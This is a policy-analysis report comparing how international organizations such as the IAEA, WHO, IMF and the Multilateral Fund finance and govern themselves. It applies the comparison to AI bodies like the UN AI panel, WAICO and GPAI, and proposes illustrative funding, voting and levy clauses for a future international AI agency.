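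The panel's latest estimate for 2027–2029 was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. Governments settled on $695 million, 41% to 57% of the estimated need. Only $360 million of this was new, and the other $335 million was carried over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which called the package adequate. Many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The carryover doesn't explain the gap between the package and the estimate, because the $695 million already includes it, though donors could reasonably ask why a fund with so much unspent money needed a large new pledge.

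The fund's history does not suggest that regular needs studies produce steady growth. Governments pledged $240 million for its first three years, 1991–1993. In each of the next ten rounds they pledged between $400 million and $500 million in new money, while inflation cut the value of a dollar by almost half. The 2021–2023 round, the last of these, totaled $540 million, including $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol concludes Multilateral Fund replenishment talks*.

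Governments then sharply raised the total to just under $1 billion for 2024–2026, the largest replenishment ever, with much of it meant for reducing HFCs, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The increase coincided with a new legal deadline, as the Kigali Amendment required most developing countries to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024. The total for 2027–2029 is roughly 30% lower, although many of the HFC reductions are still ahead.

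The expert study at least shows everyone how far a pledge falls below the estimated need. The IAEA also publishes a list of unfunded work, but its regular budget requests no longer cover its full needs. At the Multilateral Fund, independent experts estimate the need before governments have settled on a figure. They also look at later periods, and expect needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and only $600 million to $700 million in 2033–2035, as countries finish more of the work.

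The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, also raised less in its latest round. By November 2026, donors had promised over $4.5 billion for its ninth replenishment, including new money from Denmark and South Korea, the GEF announced. That was about 16% less than the $5.33 billion raised for the eighth in 2022, even before inflation, though late pledges may reduce the difference. Donors gave less even though the GEF gives them more formal power than the Multilateral Fund does. If the GEF's Council votes, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that provided 60% of the contributions, which protects donors from being outvoted.

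### Earmarks as a substitute for votes

Rich governments that cannot get extra votes may seek control in other ways. Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, argue that letting these governments earmark their contributions can substitute for weighted voting. Weighted votes let large donors influence how an organization spends everyone's money, while an earmark gives a donor control only over its own contribution.

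According to this theory, donors ask for weighted votes at development banks and for looser rules on earmarking at the UN. Development banks work more like companies, and their members accept that those who put in more money should have more say. In the UN system, members expect political and legal equality, so a proposal to give rich countries more votes would meet strong resistance.

Graham and Serdaru tested this on international funds that finance climate projects. They compared the funds' rules on voting and earmarking. Where official documents were missing or unclear, they asked staff whether contributors could choose the projects their money paid for. They found weighted voting at funds associated with development banks. At UN funds, which were expected to treat members equally, wealthy states pursued permissive earmarking rules instead. For example, UN-REDD, the UN's programme on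 reducing emissions from deforestation, allows contributions to be earmarked for specific countries or outcomes.

This comparison has an advantage over one between the IMF and the IAEA because the funds all deal with climate change and share many donors, but it covers only a small number of funds. Donors may also choose where to create a fund according to the control they expect to have there, so the setting is not independent of what they want. Graham and Serdaru suggest their theory can help explain such "forum-shopping".

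Browne, in *Rethinking governance in international climate finance*, finds the opposite trend, in which each new principle in climate finance has moved authority away from contributors and towards recipient countries. Both findings could be right, since developing countries may win more seats and more say on a fund's board while donors respond by restricting what the board can do with their money.

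The theory fits the WHO fairly well, since its members have equal votes and its donors earmark heavily. But the WHO's charter had always allowed earmarks, so donors did not have to seek a new rule. This suggests that if a charter gives every member an equal vote over the budget but does not limit earmarking, members may have little money to vote on.

### Rules or willingness to pay

Governments took decisions on all four bodies in 2023, which makes that year a useful comparison:

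| | Decision in 2023 | Most recent position |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA regular budget | Zero real growth for 2024–2025 | Zero nominal growth for 2026–2027 |
| WHO dues | 20% increase | Another 20% increase, but the largest payer has left |
| IMF quotas | 50% increase approved | Not in effect by late August 2026 |
| Multilateral Fund | Just under $1 billion for 2024–2026 | $695 million for 2027–2029 |

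Mostly the same large contributors held one budget flat and agreed to large increases elsewhere, so they had no general policy in 2023 of refusing money to international organizations. But the differences don't consistently match the voting rules. The WHO and the IAEA both have equal votes in their assemblies and usually decide by consensus, yet only the WHO got more. The WHO and the Multilateral Fund each had a recent reason to spend, the pandemic for the WHO and the Kigali Amendment for the Fund. The IAEA's director general had not asked for real growth.

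The later decisions make willingness to pay look even more important. The Multilateral Fund, the GEF and the WHO's base budget all shrank in the mid-2020s, under three different sets of rules. The IAEA got no increase for inflation, and the IMF could not complete the increase its members had already approved. When large contributors want to spend less, neither weighted votes nor a needs study stops them. Budgets can also grow under unchanged rules, as when the IAEA's members agreed to a 10% rise in 2003 while keeping the two-thirds rule and the habit of consensus.

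Druschke and Nievas offer a wider comparison, with data since 1920 on more than 50 organizations. In their latest figures, the UN system, where votes are mostly equal, pays out 0.066% of world GDP a year. The IMF pays out 0.036%, and the World Bank's two main lending arms pay out 0.028% and 0.019%. Equal voting has evidently not kept the UN system's total small, but donors earmark most of the UN's money, so a large part of it never comes under an equal vote. The IMF and World Bank figures are also mainly loans that borrowers repay, so they are a poor measure of what governments give up.

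The same data suggest that voting rules are more closely related to where money goes. Developing countries that had a military alliance with a G7 member, one of seven large rich democracies, received 80% more from the World Bank's main lending arm and 176% more from the IMF than otherwise similar countries. Druschke and Nievas found no such pattern at the UN, but there they tested ties to Security Council members instead of the G7, so they may have missed the influence of large donors such as Germany and Japan. Other differences between countries could also explain part of the lending pattern, although the analysis controls for factors including trade, distance and former colonial ties.

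They calculate that countries in the poorest fifth of the world pay 26 times as much per IMF vote, relative to GDP, as countries in the richest fifth. This mostly reflects differences in income, because most IMF votes cost every country the same sum, which is a larger share of a smaller economy. It does not show that poor countries pay a larger share of their GDP to the IMF in total.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of a rule. A loan to a government in crisis, a new production line for refrigerators and a nuclear inspection have different costs and different supporters at home. Finance ministries usually handle the IMF, while environment or foreign ministries handle the others. Founders also chose the rules with the task in mind, and countries that expected to lend large sums had good reason to insist on weighted votes. The best evidence would come from an organization that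 changed its funding rule while its members and task stayed the same. The WHO comes closest, because it adopted a timetable for higher dues in 2022 and two increases followed. But the pandemic had changed members' view of its task at about the same time, so the increases can't be attributed to the timetable alone.

It is easier to say what rules decide directly, which is who has to act for a budget to grow and what happens if they do not. Take a large contributor that would accept some growth but has other priorities and does nothing. The consequences differ a great deal:

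- At the IAEA, members usually fall back on last year's figure, sometimes adjusted for prices.
- At the IMF, the existing quotas stay in place indefinitely. The organization keeps its capital, but growth waits until that contributor consents, if its share is large enough.
- At the Multilateral Fund, pledges cover only three years. If donors do nothing, new money stops, so those who want to keep the fund running have to negotiate.
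- At a fee-funded body such as WIPO, income can grow with use without any new decision.

A fund whose pledges expire is the most vulnerable if donors change their minds, but it also gives supporters a regular chance to win a large increase. Since 2021, the Multilateral Fund's total has risen and fallen much more than the IAEA's regular budget has. Permanent quotas protect what an organization already has but slow its growth.

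A government determined to pay less can probably do so under any of these arrangements. The default matters more for governments that are willing to pay but not in a hurry, as the United States appears to be on IMF quotas. The Biden administration backed the quota increase in 2023 and the Trump administration asked Congress for it, but it was still not in effect 21 months after the first deadline.

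## How existing and proposed AI bodies are funded and governed

Governments have set up several international bodies and networks for AI since 2020, but none can inspect AI developers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Two, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, belong to the UN and have no budget of their own. China has led the creation of a separate organization with dues and a voting rule. Richer countries mostly cooperate through a loose network of national institutes and a partnership at the OECD, whose members are mainly wealthy democracies.

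### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, neither of which covers military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together once a year.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides no new money for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI or the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The secretary-general has to provide staff support for both "within existing resources and mandates". Governments, companies, foundations and other donors may make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries, so some poorer countries' attendance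 may depend on donors.

This limit is stricter than the IAEA's zero-growth policies, which started from a budget that had already grown. The UN's members put the limit in the founding text, and "existing resources" then shrank when they cut the UN's budget for 2026. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has a central role in organizing both bodies, was already short of staff. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that the office had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. During budget talks in December 2024, the UN's advisory committee on budgets had recommended phasing in the money for this work and clarifying some of the office's functions. That was reasonable for a new office, but the UN cut its workforce before the office had built up a permanent staff.

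The Panel has still produced results quickly. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released a preliminary report on 1 July covering seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. A panel that summarizes other people's research needs little money, and the UN's climate panel has long relied on voluntary contributions and unpaid scientists. The lack of a budget would matter much more if members asked the AI panel to test models or investigate accidents, because that work requires laboratory staff and computing power.

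The Panel has said that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The same problem applies to the Panel's funding. If governments wait for clear evidence of danger before paying for more staff, the Panel will have the fewest staff when its warnings would be most useful.

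Neither body makes decisions that bind governments. The secretary-general recommends the panel's 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them, but the founding resolution has no rule for settling disagreements over their annual report. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN meeting, and its co-chairs write a summary. Any new money from the UN's regular budget would have to go through the Assembly's Fifth Committee, where members try to avoid a vote.

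The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. The promise to use existing resources probably made this easier, since no government had to approve any spending.

The resolution has one provision that could lead to growth. The Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which it first decided to create them. The review will take place in the session that opens in September 2027. Members could then give the Panel a budget, leave it as it is or end it. The resolution does not specify what happens if they cannot agree.

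### Donors with an interest in the findings

Voluntary funding is a particular risk for a panel that assesses a rich industry. The resolution requires experts to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and it allows no more than two from the same country or employer. It requires only that the UN publish donations. A company whose products the Panel assesses could therefore donate openly without breaking the resolution's rules, though the UN may have other rules on gifts. Tech Policy Press argues that the UN needs clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money.

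The concern became more pressing in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. These ties differ from donations to the Panel, but they would be harder to dismiss if the same donors also funded its work.

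The UN has also looked to donors to fund its wider AI work. According to IISD (2025), the secretary-general prepared a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance, according to Carnegie (2026), an American think tank. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 29 countries signed the organization's charter on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. More countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*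 (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, counts every country that signed the WAICO agreement as a member. But the agreement takes effect only after three countries have ratified it, and signing does not oblige a country to ratify. In late August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, still could not tell when most signatories would ratify.

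WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Its tasks include training, shared technical standards and matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. It has a Council, where all members meet, and a secretariat in Shanghai.

The Council has to seek consensus. If it fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras mentions no separate rule for the budget. The number of votes needed depends heavily on how many countries ratify and turn up:

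| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend and all vote | Votes to pass if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, but these are correct only if some members present abstain. He is right that an organization with three members would hardly be multilateral. The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but he warns that its future will be in doubt if few others join.

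WAICO's voting rule resembles the OPCW's but lacks its 24-hour limit on further talks. Members could argue indefinitely over whether they have made "every effort" to agree, so a reluctant government may find it easier to delay a vote.

### Who will pay for WAICO

Magliveras explains that Article 9 of the agreement allows income from members' annual dues, joint projects, and outside gifts from governments, international organizations, companies or individuals. The Council has to approve each source, and the money must not restrict or distort the organization's purposes. That is a stronger safeguard than the UN resolution's publication rule, although a Council that needs the money may be reluctant to refuse it. The clause on projects presumably lets WAICO sell services, so part of its income could grow with demand.

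The Council will base each member's dues on its class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider the member's level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class has a set number of units, and a member's bill is that number multiplied by the value of one unit.

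Suppose WAICO has 37 members, with China at 50 units, nine others at 5 units each and the remaining 27 at 1 unit each. China would owe 50 of the 122 units, or 41% of the dues, only slightly less than the United States and China together owe at the IAEA. A 10% budget increase would raise the charge per unit, and therefore every member's dues, by 10%. The budget could grow without a higher charge per unit if members moved up a class or new members joined. UPU members have traditionally chosen their own class, within limits, which gives them a chance to keep their dues low. Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO's founders chose this model over others.

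These numbers are illustrative, because WAICO had not settled its scale when Magliveras wrote, and he reports no budget figure. The financial regulations, which the Council still had to adopt, should supply the details. If dues are small, China could make up the difference through donations or by paying for the headquarters, but WAICO would then depend on what one government chose to give each year.

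The agreement has a route to growth that the IAEA Statute lacks. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, which Magliveras compares to the UPU's cooperatives. Some UPU members finance those cooperatives in exchange for services. If WAICO copied this model, willing members could pay for more work without raising everyone's dues. But members who cannot pay might get less of the help that drew them to WAICO.

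A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes its outstanding dues.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Fifteen founding members, including France and Canada, launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to connect governments with AI researchers. The OECD hosted its secretariat under a temporary arrangement with Canada and France that ran out in December 2023. According to GPAI (2024), members could not agree on a replacement, so they extended the arrangement for six months while a working group looked for a permanent solution.

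GPAI's members considered a secretariat outside the OECD but chose to merge GPAI with the OECD's own AI work, partly to reduce costs and duplication. In June 2024 their senior officials approved the plan and gave ministers two days to comment. The plan would count as approved if nobody commented in that time. The merger therefore went through without ministers having to act, unlike an IAEA amendment, which is delayed when governments do nothing.

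All OECD and GPAI countries now take part on an equal footing in the merged partnership, which follows the OECD's financial rules. Their delegates meet in a plenary, which decides by consensus on the work programme, the budget and new members. A single government can therefore block a budget increase, and the 2024 plan does not provide for a vote if consensus fails.

The partnership's regular budget does not cover all of its costs. The country that chairs the yearly meeting of ministers is expected to pay for it, and members can hold fewer of these meetings if money is short. Canada, France and Japan each fund a national centre that supports the partnership's experts. These arrangements keep the shared budget small, but those governments can expand or close their centres without asking other members.

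### The network of AI safety institutes

National institutes that test advanced AI models began working as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The first ten participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to share research and run joint tests, but did not sign a treaty or set dues. At the launch, governments and foundations committed over $11 million specifically to research on AI-generated content rather than to a common budget.

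Each government decides how much its own institute receives. Britain initially put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Canada announced C$50 million over five years. This arrangement can grow quickly, because a government that wants more testing can pay for it without persuading anyone else. It can also change just as quickly, as it did in 2025 when the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. Other participants had no vote.

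The main terms of the four arrangements are:

| | Who pays | How members decide | How the budget could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | The UN's existing budget and donors | No voting rule for the Panel; the General Assembly decides on its future | Donations, or a new decision at the review that starts in 2027–2028 |
| WAICO | Members' dues, donors and project revenue | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | Higher dues, new members, projects or gifts |
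| GPAI | The partnership's budget under OECD rules, host countries and national centres | Consensus | Consensus on a larger budget, or extra national spending |
| Network of institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | No binding votes | Each government decides for itself |

### Proposals for a stronger AI agency

Proposals for a more powerful body have usually concentrated on what it would do. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, described four possible institutions, including one to set safety standards and another for joint safety research. The paper discussed whether governments would take part, but did not work out a budget, a scale of dues or a voting formula. An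 agency that copied the IAEA's inspections and kept its financial rules would be exposed to the same flat budgets and late payments.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI made the main official case for starting small. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it recommended the Panel, the Dialogue, a light AI office within the UN, and a global fund, financed by public and private donors, to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. It did not recommend a new agency at that point, but thought governments might need one with powers to monitor and enforce rules if the risks became more serious.

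The advisers' approach had a practical advantage, since governments created the Panel and the Dialogue within a year of the report. But their later step would require a new agreement, and the 2025 resolution contains no trigger for it, such as a type of accident or a level of AI capability. Governments would have to negotiate powers and money when a dangerous technology had made control over both most valuable.

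Some proposals for joint AI development address funding more directly because they need so much of it. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory and estimated that it would cost tens of billions of euros over the first three years. By comparison, the IAEA's regular budget for three years is about €1.3 billion. Governments could not run such a laboratory on spare staff time and occasional donations, so they would have to commit large sums before it had any results.

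*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, draws on Intelsat, which Western governments founded in 1964 to build a global communications satellite system. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment share depended on its use of the satellites, so a member that used the system more had to put in more capital and usually gained votes.

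That rule tied funding to demand, unlike the funding rules of the IAEA and the UN's AI bodies. It worked for a business with paying customers, and an AI laboratory that sold access to its models might use something similar. It would be much harder to fund an inspectorate this way, because the companies and countries that need the most inspection have no reason to buy more of it. Shares based on investment would also give the United States and China most of the votes, and most WAICO signatories very few.

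## Funding and voting clauses for an international AI body

Most proposals for an international AI agency leave out how it would pay its staff. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) comes closest to a funding plan, with five funding principles and cost estimates based on 20 existing organizations. By those estimates, a body that summarizes AI research would cost $5 million to $50 million a year, and one that enforces standards would cost $50 million to $500 million.

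Take an agency that starts where those two ranges meet, on $50 million a year. Its first job is narrow: it sets safety tests for advanced AI models and checks that developers carry them out. Its founders think it may later have to inspect data centres, so they want a charter that lets its budget grow. Eight clauses could help. Researchers have already proposed versions of some, and the rest are inferences from the history of older organizations:

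| Clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| Dues pay for all core functions | Published proposal |
| Limits and overhead charges on earmarked gifts | Published proposal for the limits; the charge is inferred from the WHO |
| Separate votes for separate programmes | Inferred from the IAEA |
| Fallback budget that rises with prices and workload | Inferred from the IAEA and WIPO |
| A majority to block an increase, instead of one to approve it | Inferred from the IAEA and the UN |
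| Limit on any one payer's share | Published proposal |
| Reserve against late payment | Published in outline; the size is inferred from the IAEA's cash crisis |
| Levy on AI computing or investment, with a floor | Published as a national tax; the international version and the floor are inferred from older levies |

The percentages and dollar amounts in the clauses, and all the budget calculations that use them, are illustrative.

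### Dues, gifts and separate votes

> Members pay for all core functions through assessed contributions. A decision that adds a core function must also provide the dues to pay for it.

The first sentence follows Curl's principle that an AI organization should be able to do its core work even if every donor withdrew. Curl argues that an AI body needs this protection because almost any decision that seems to favour the United States or China will upset the other. Such a clause would have prevented the IAEA from relying on donors to fund most of its nuclear security programme.

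The founders would probably ask for less, because they would have to pay from the first year for everything they asked for. Members could also get around the clause by calling a new task a pilot project and leaving it to donors. Listing core functions in the charter would make that harder. The draft treaty in *Article III*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that argues superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction, makes a similar distinction. Dues pay for the regular budget, and governments may give extra for safety research and for helping members use safe AI.

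> Donors may restrict gifts only to programmes that members have approved, and never to standard-setting or inspections. No donor may supply more than a quarter of a programme's money. Each restricted gift must cover the full cost of administering it.

Standards and inspections need special protection because earmarks do the most harm there. Daugirdas (2021) warns in *Funding Global Governance* that relying heavily on earmarked money is particularly risky when an organization sets standards or publicly criticizes its own members. An AI inspectorate would do both. Curl summarizes the rules Daugirdas suggests: a minimum number of donors for each project, a limit on any one donor's share of a programme, and a list of acceptable restrictions. For example, a donor could reserve its money for vaccines, but not for vaccines made in its own country.

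The overhead charge would stop dues from subsidizing donors' grants. Suppose administration costs 20% of what a grant spends on activities, but the agency charges 13%, as the WHO does. Every $1 million of donor-funded activities then uses $70,000 of the dues that members control together.

The agency would lose some gifts because of these limits. A foundation that wanted to pay for a whole testing laboratory would need at least three partners, and it might build the laboratory elsewhere instead. Members might also relax the limits when money was short, as UN members eventually dropped the ban on earmarks that Graham describes. Putting the limits in the charter rather than in financial regulations would make them harder to loosen.

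> Members vote separately on the budget for safety work and the budget for technical assistance.

Many members of an AI body would probably care more about assistance than about inspections. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on funding such assistance sorts countries into five tiers, from those just starting with AI to those developing it (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). At the IAEA, the informal link between assistance and safeguards makes extra inspections more expensive. Separate votes on the two budgets would let each grow at its own pace.

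Poorer members would lose a strong bargaining tool, and richer members would lose a fairly cheap way to win support for inspections. Delegates could still trade one vote for the other in private, and no charter can prevent that. A more serious risk is that a majority with little interest in inspections could vote down the safety budget, so each programme would need its own fallback.

### Growth without a new agreement every year

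> If members do not adopt a budget in time, last year's budget applies, raised by inflation and by half of the growth in workload. The increase for workload may not exceed 5% a year.

As a formula:

new budget = old budget × (1 + inflation) × (1 + half of workload growth, up to 5%)

With 3% inflation and a 6% rise in workload, a $50 million budget becomes 50 × 1.03 × 1.03, or $53.0 million. If the workload doubled, the 5% limit would apply, and the budget would be 50 × 1.03 × 1.05, or $54.1 million. Counting only half of the workload growth keeps some pressure on the secretariat to work more efficiently.

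The clause changes what happens when negotiations fail. Under the IAEA's practice and WIPO's treaty, the budget stays at last year's figure when members fail to agree, so delay favours those who want no growth. Under the indexed version, delay would favour growth, and governments could no longer freeze the budget by refusing to negotiate.

If the agency's budget depends on its workload, the secretariat should not be able to raise the budget by scheduling more visits. At the IAEA, some kinds of visit have increased far faster than the number of facilities. A safer measure of workload would be the number of developers and facilities that the agency's rules cover, as confirmed by an outside auditor.

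Computing power would be a poor measure to tie the body's budget to. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A $50 million budget that grew at that rate would reach about $4.9 billion after five years.

The fallback could also become a ceiling. If members know the budget will rise by a reasonable amount anyway, few will make the effort to argue for more, even after a serious accident.

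> The increase for workload takes effect unless a majority of all members votes to cancel it. The increase for inflation always takes effect.

In an agency with 100 members who all vote, the number needed to stop an increase depends on the rule:

| Rule | Members needed to stop an increase |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 |
| Two-thirds needed to approve | 34 |
| Majority needed to block | 51 |

Under the last rule, a government that stays away or gives its delegate no instructions in effect supports the increase. Silence similarly counted as approval when GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work.

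Large payers would lose the most under this clause, because they can stop an IAEA budget by objecting but would need many allies to stop the AI body's. They could still withhold payment, so the clause would mainly affect governments that are willing to pay but slow to decide.

### Limits on dependence and a reserve for late payment

The United States and China would owe much of the money under any realistic scale. Together they owe about 42% under the UN scale. Curl prefers scales that reflect what each member gains from an organization. The International Maritime Organization charges members according to the size of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization according to their share of trade. The closest equivalent for an AI agency might be share of AI computing, which is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power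 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

> No member pays more than 25% of assessed contributions.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to watch for signs that people are losing control of AI systems, recommends explicit limits on the share that any single funder or group of neighbouring countries may provide. Curl also thinks an agency that based dues on its members' AI activity would have to cap them. The effect of a 25% cap depends on the scale:

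| Scale | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Share of AI computing | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Share of AI computing, with a 25% cap | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the last row, the cap moves 47 percentage points of the American share to the other members. That would raise China's share to about 27%, so China reaches the cap too. The remaining members, which together have 18% of the computing, then pay half of the dues.

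Members with less computing might reasonably refuse a cap, since it would charge them more to make the agency less dependent on its largest payers. Even with the cap, the two largest would provide half of the agency's income. A joint limit of 40% would reduce that dependence, but the other members' share of the budget would then be more than three times their share of computing. The UN scale would be easier to negotiate because governments already accept it elsewhere, and under that scale the cap would not change anyone's bill unless an important member stayed out.

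> The agency keeps a reserve equal to half its annual budget and may use it only when dues are late. Late dues carry interest and, once paid, refill the reserve.

If a member that owes 25% pays a year late, the agency is short by a quarter of its budget. If two such members pay late, it is short by half, or $25 million in the first year. The IAEA's working capital fund is far too small to cover a delay of that kind.

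Founders could pay the $25 million for the reserve when they join, which would raise their first bill by half. They could instead add a 5% surcharge to dues, but the reserve would then take ten years to build if the budget did not grow, and the agency would be exposed until then.

The reserve might encourage late payment, because governments may feel less guilty about paying late if nobody loses a salary. Charging interest on late payments would help. Curl also suggests that members who neither pay nor agree on a payment plan could lose services such as model evaluations, emergency assistance or access to computing power. But an agency with a reserve can be lenient when a government really cannot pay. During Greece's debt crisis, the physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees and let it remain a member.

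If a member that pays 25% of the budget stopped paying, a reserve of this size would cover the shortfall for two years, which should be long enough to negotiate a new scale of contributions or reduce staff gradually.

### A levy on AI computing or investment

> Companies that build AI data centres pay a fixed percentage of what they invest. Governments collect this levy and pass it on to the body. If the levy raises less than the guaranteed floor, members pay the difference as dues.

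The levy's rate could be tiny. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. TrendForce puts the total for nine American and Chinese cloud companies, including those four, at $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. To raise $50 million from the nine companies, the agency would have to charge about 0.005%, or $52 for every $1 million invested.

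An AI body could instead charge for computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. To raise $50 million a year, the body would need to charge $2.92 per H100-equivalent, less than 0.01% of the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the industry would provide steady funding for monitoring, audits and enforcement, which is otherwise hard to find. Tax collectors could also count the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that although a trained model may be intangible software, developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy.

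Governments would still have to agree on what to charge for. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, data centre electricity, company revenue and tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes a disagreement over whether AI needs new kinds of tax. Investment figures are easy to find in company accounts, but they also include spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Chips are a more precise measure, but some owners hide them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If these went uncounted, at $2.92 each, the agency would lose only $1.9 million a year, but China would pay about a third less than it should.

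Critics of national AI taxes worry about much larger effects than a 0.005% charge would have. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a tax on computing would slow AI adoption and push investment abroad. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". These are serious objections to a tax meant to slow AI or replace income taxes, but this charge is too small to do either, and companies would have little reason to move if the United States and China both collected it. The Coal and Steel Community taxed steel and could charge almost 200 times this rate.

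A stronger objection is that the body would depend on a few companies. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, so it would pay about 23% of the levy, nearly as much as the cap would allow a country to pay in dues. Epoch AI reports that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Signals in the Noise* favors philanthropic money that is independent of the companies under observation. Under a compulsory levy, companies could not legally withhold payment when they dislike an inspection, but they could lobby their governments for a lower rate, as patent users did at WIPO.

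Governments would have to pass laws to collect the levy, and the US Congress might refuse. Curl suggests a simpler supplement, a fee for compulsory audits. If about 45 companies each paid $200,000 a year, the agency would collect $9 million, or 18% of its first budget.

A levy's income could also change too quickly. TrendForce expects the nine companies to invest more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, which would raise the agency's income from $50 million to over $78 million in one year. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. If the agency hired staff as fast as its income grew, it would have to dismiss many of them when investment fell.

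### Ten years from $50 million

The next table shows what four rules would do to a $50 million budget over ten years. The results are illustrative, assume 3% annual inflation, and are in the first year's dollars. The last column shows the result if a payer that provides 25% of the money is lost and nobody makes up the difference.

| Rule | Calculation | After ten years | Without the 25% payer |
|---|---|---|---|
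| Zero nominal growth | 50 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ | $37 million | $28 million |
| Zero real growth | 50 | $50 million | $38 million |
| 5% real growth a year | 50 × 1.05¹⁰ | $81 million | $61 million |
| Levy on a base that grows 20% a year in real terms | 50 × 1.2¹⁰ | $310 million | $232 million |

If the 20% growth included inflation, the levy would bring in about $230 million instead of $310 million.

Over ten years, the budget growth rule makes a bigger difference than losing a major payer. An agency that loses a member that paid 25% of its budget but grows 5% a year in real terms ends up with 64% more money than one that keeps all its members under zero nominal growth. Real growth of 5% a year makes up for the loss in about six years, while an agency with zero real growth never recovers it. This comparison assumes that members pay the larger budgets and that the payer would have left under any of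 the rules.

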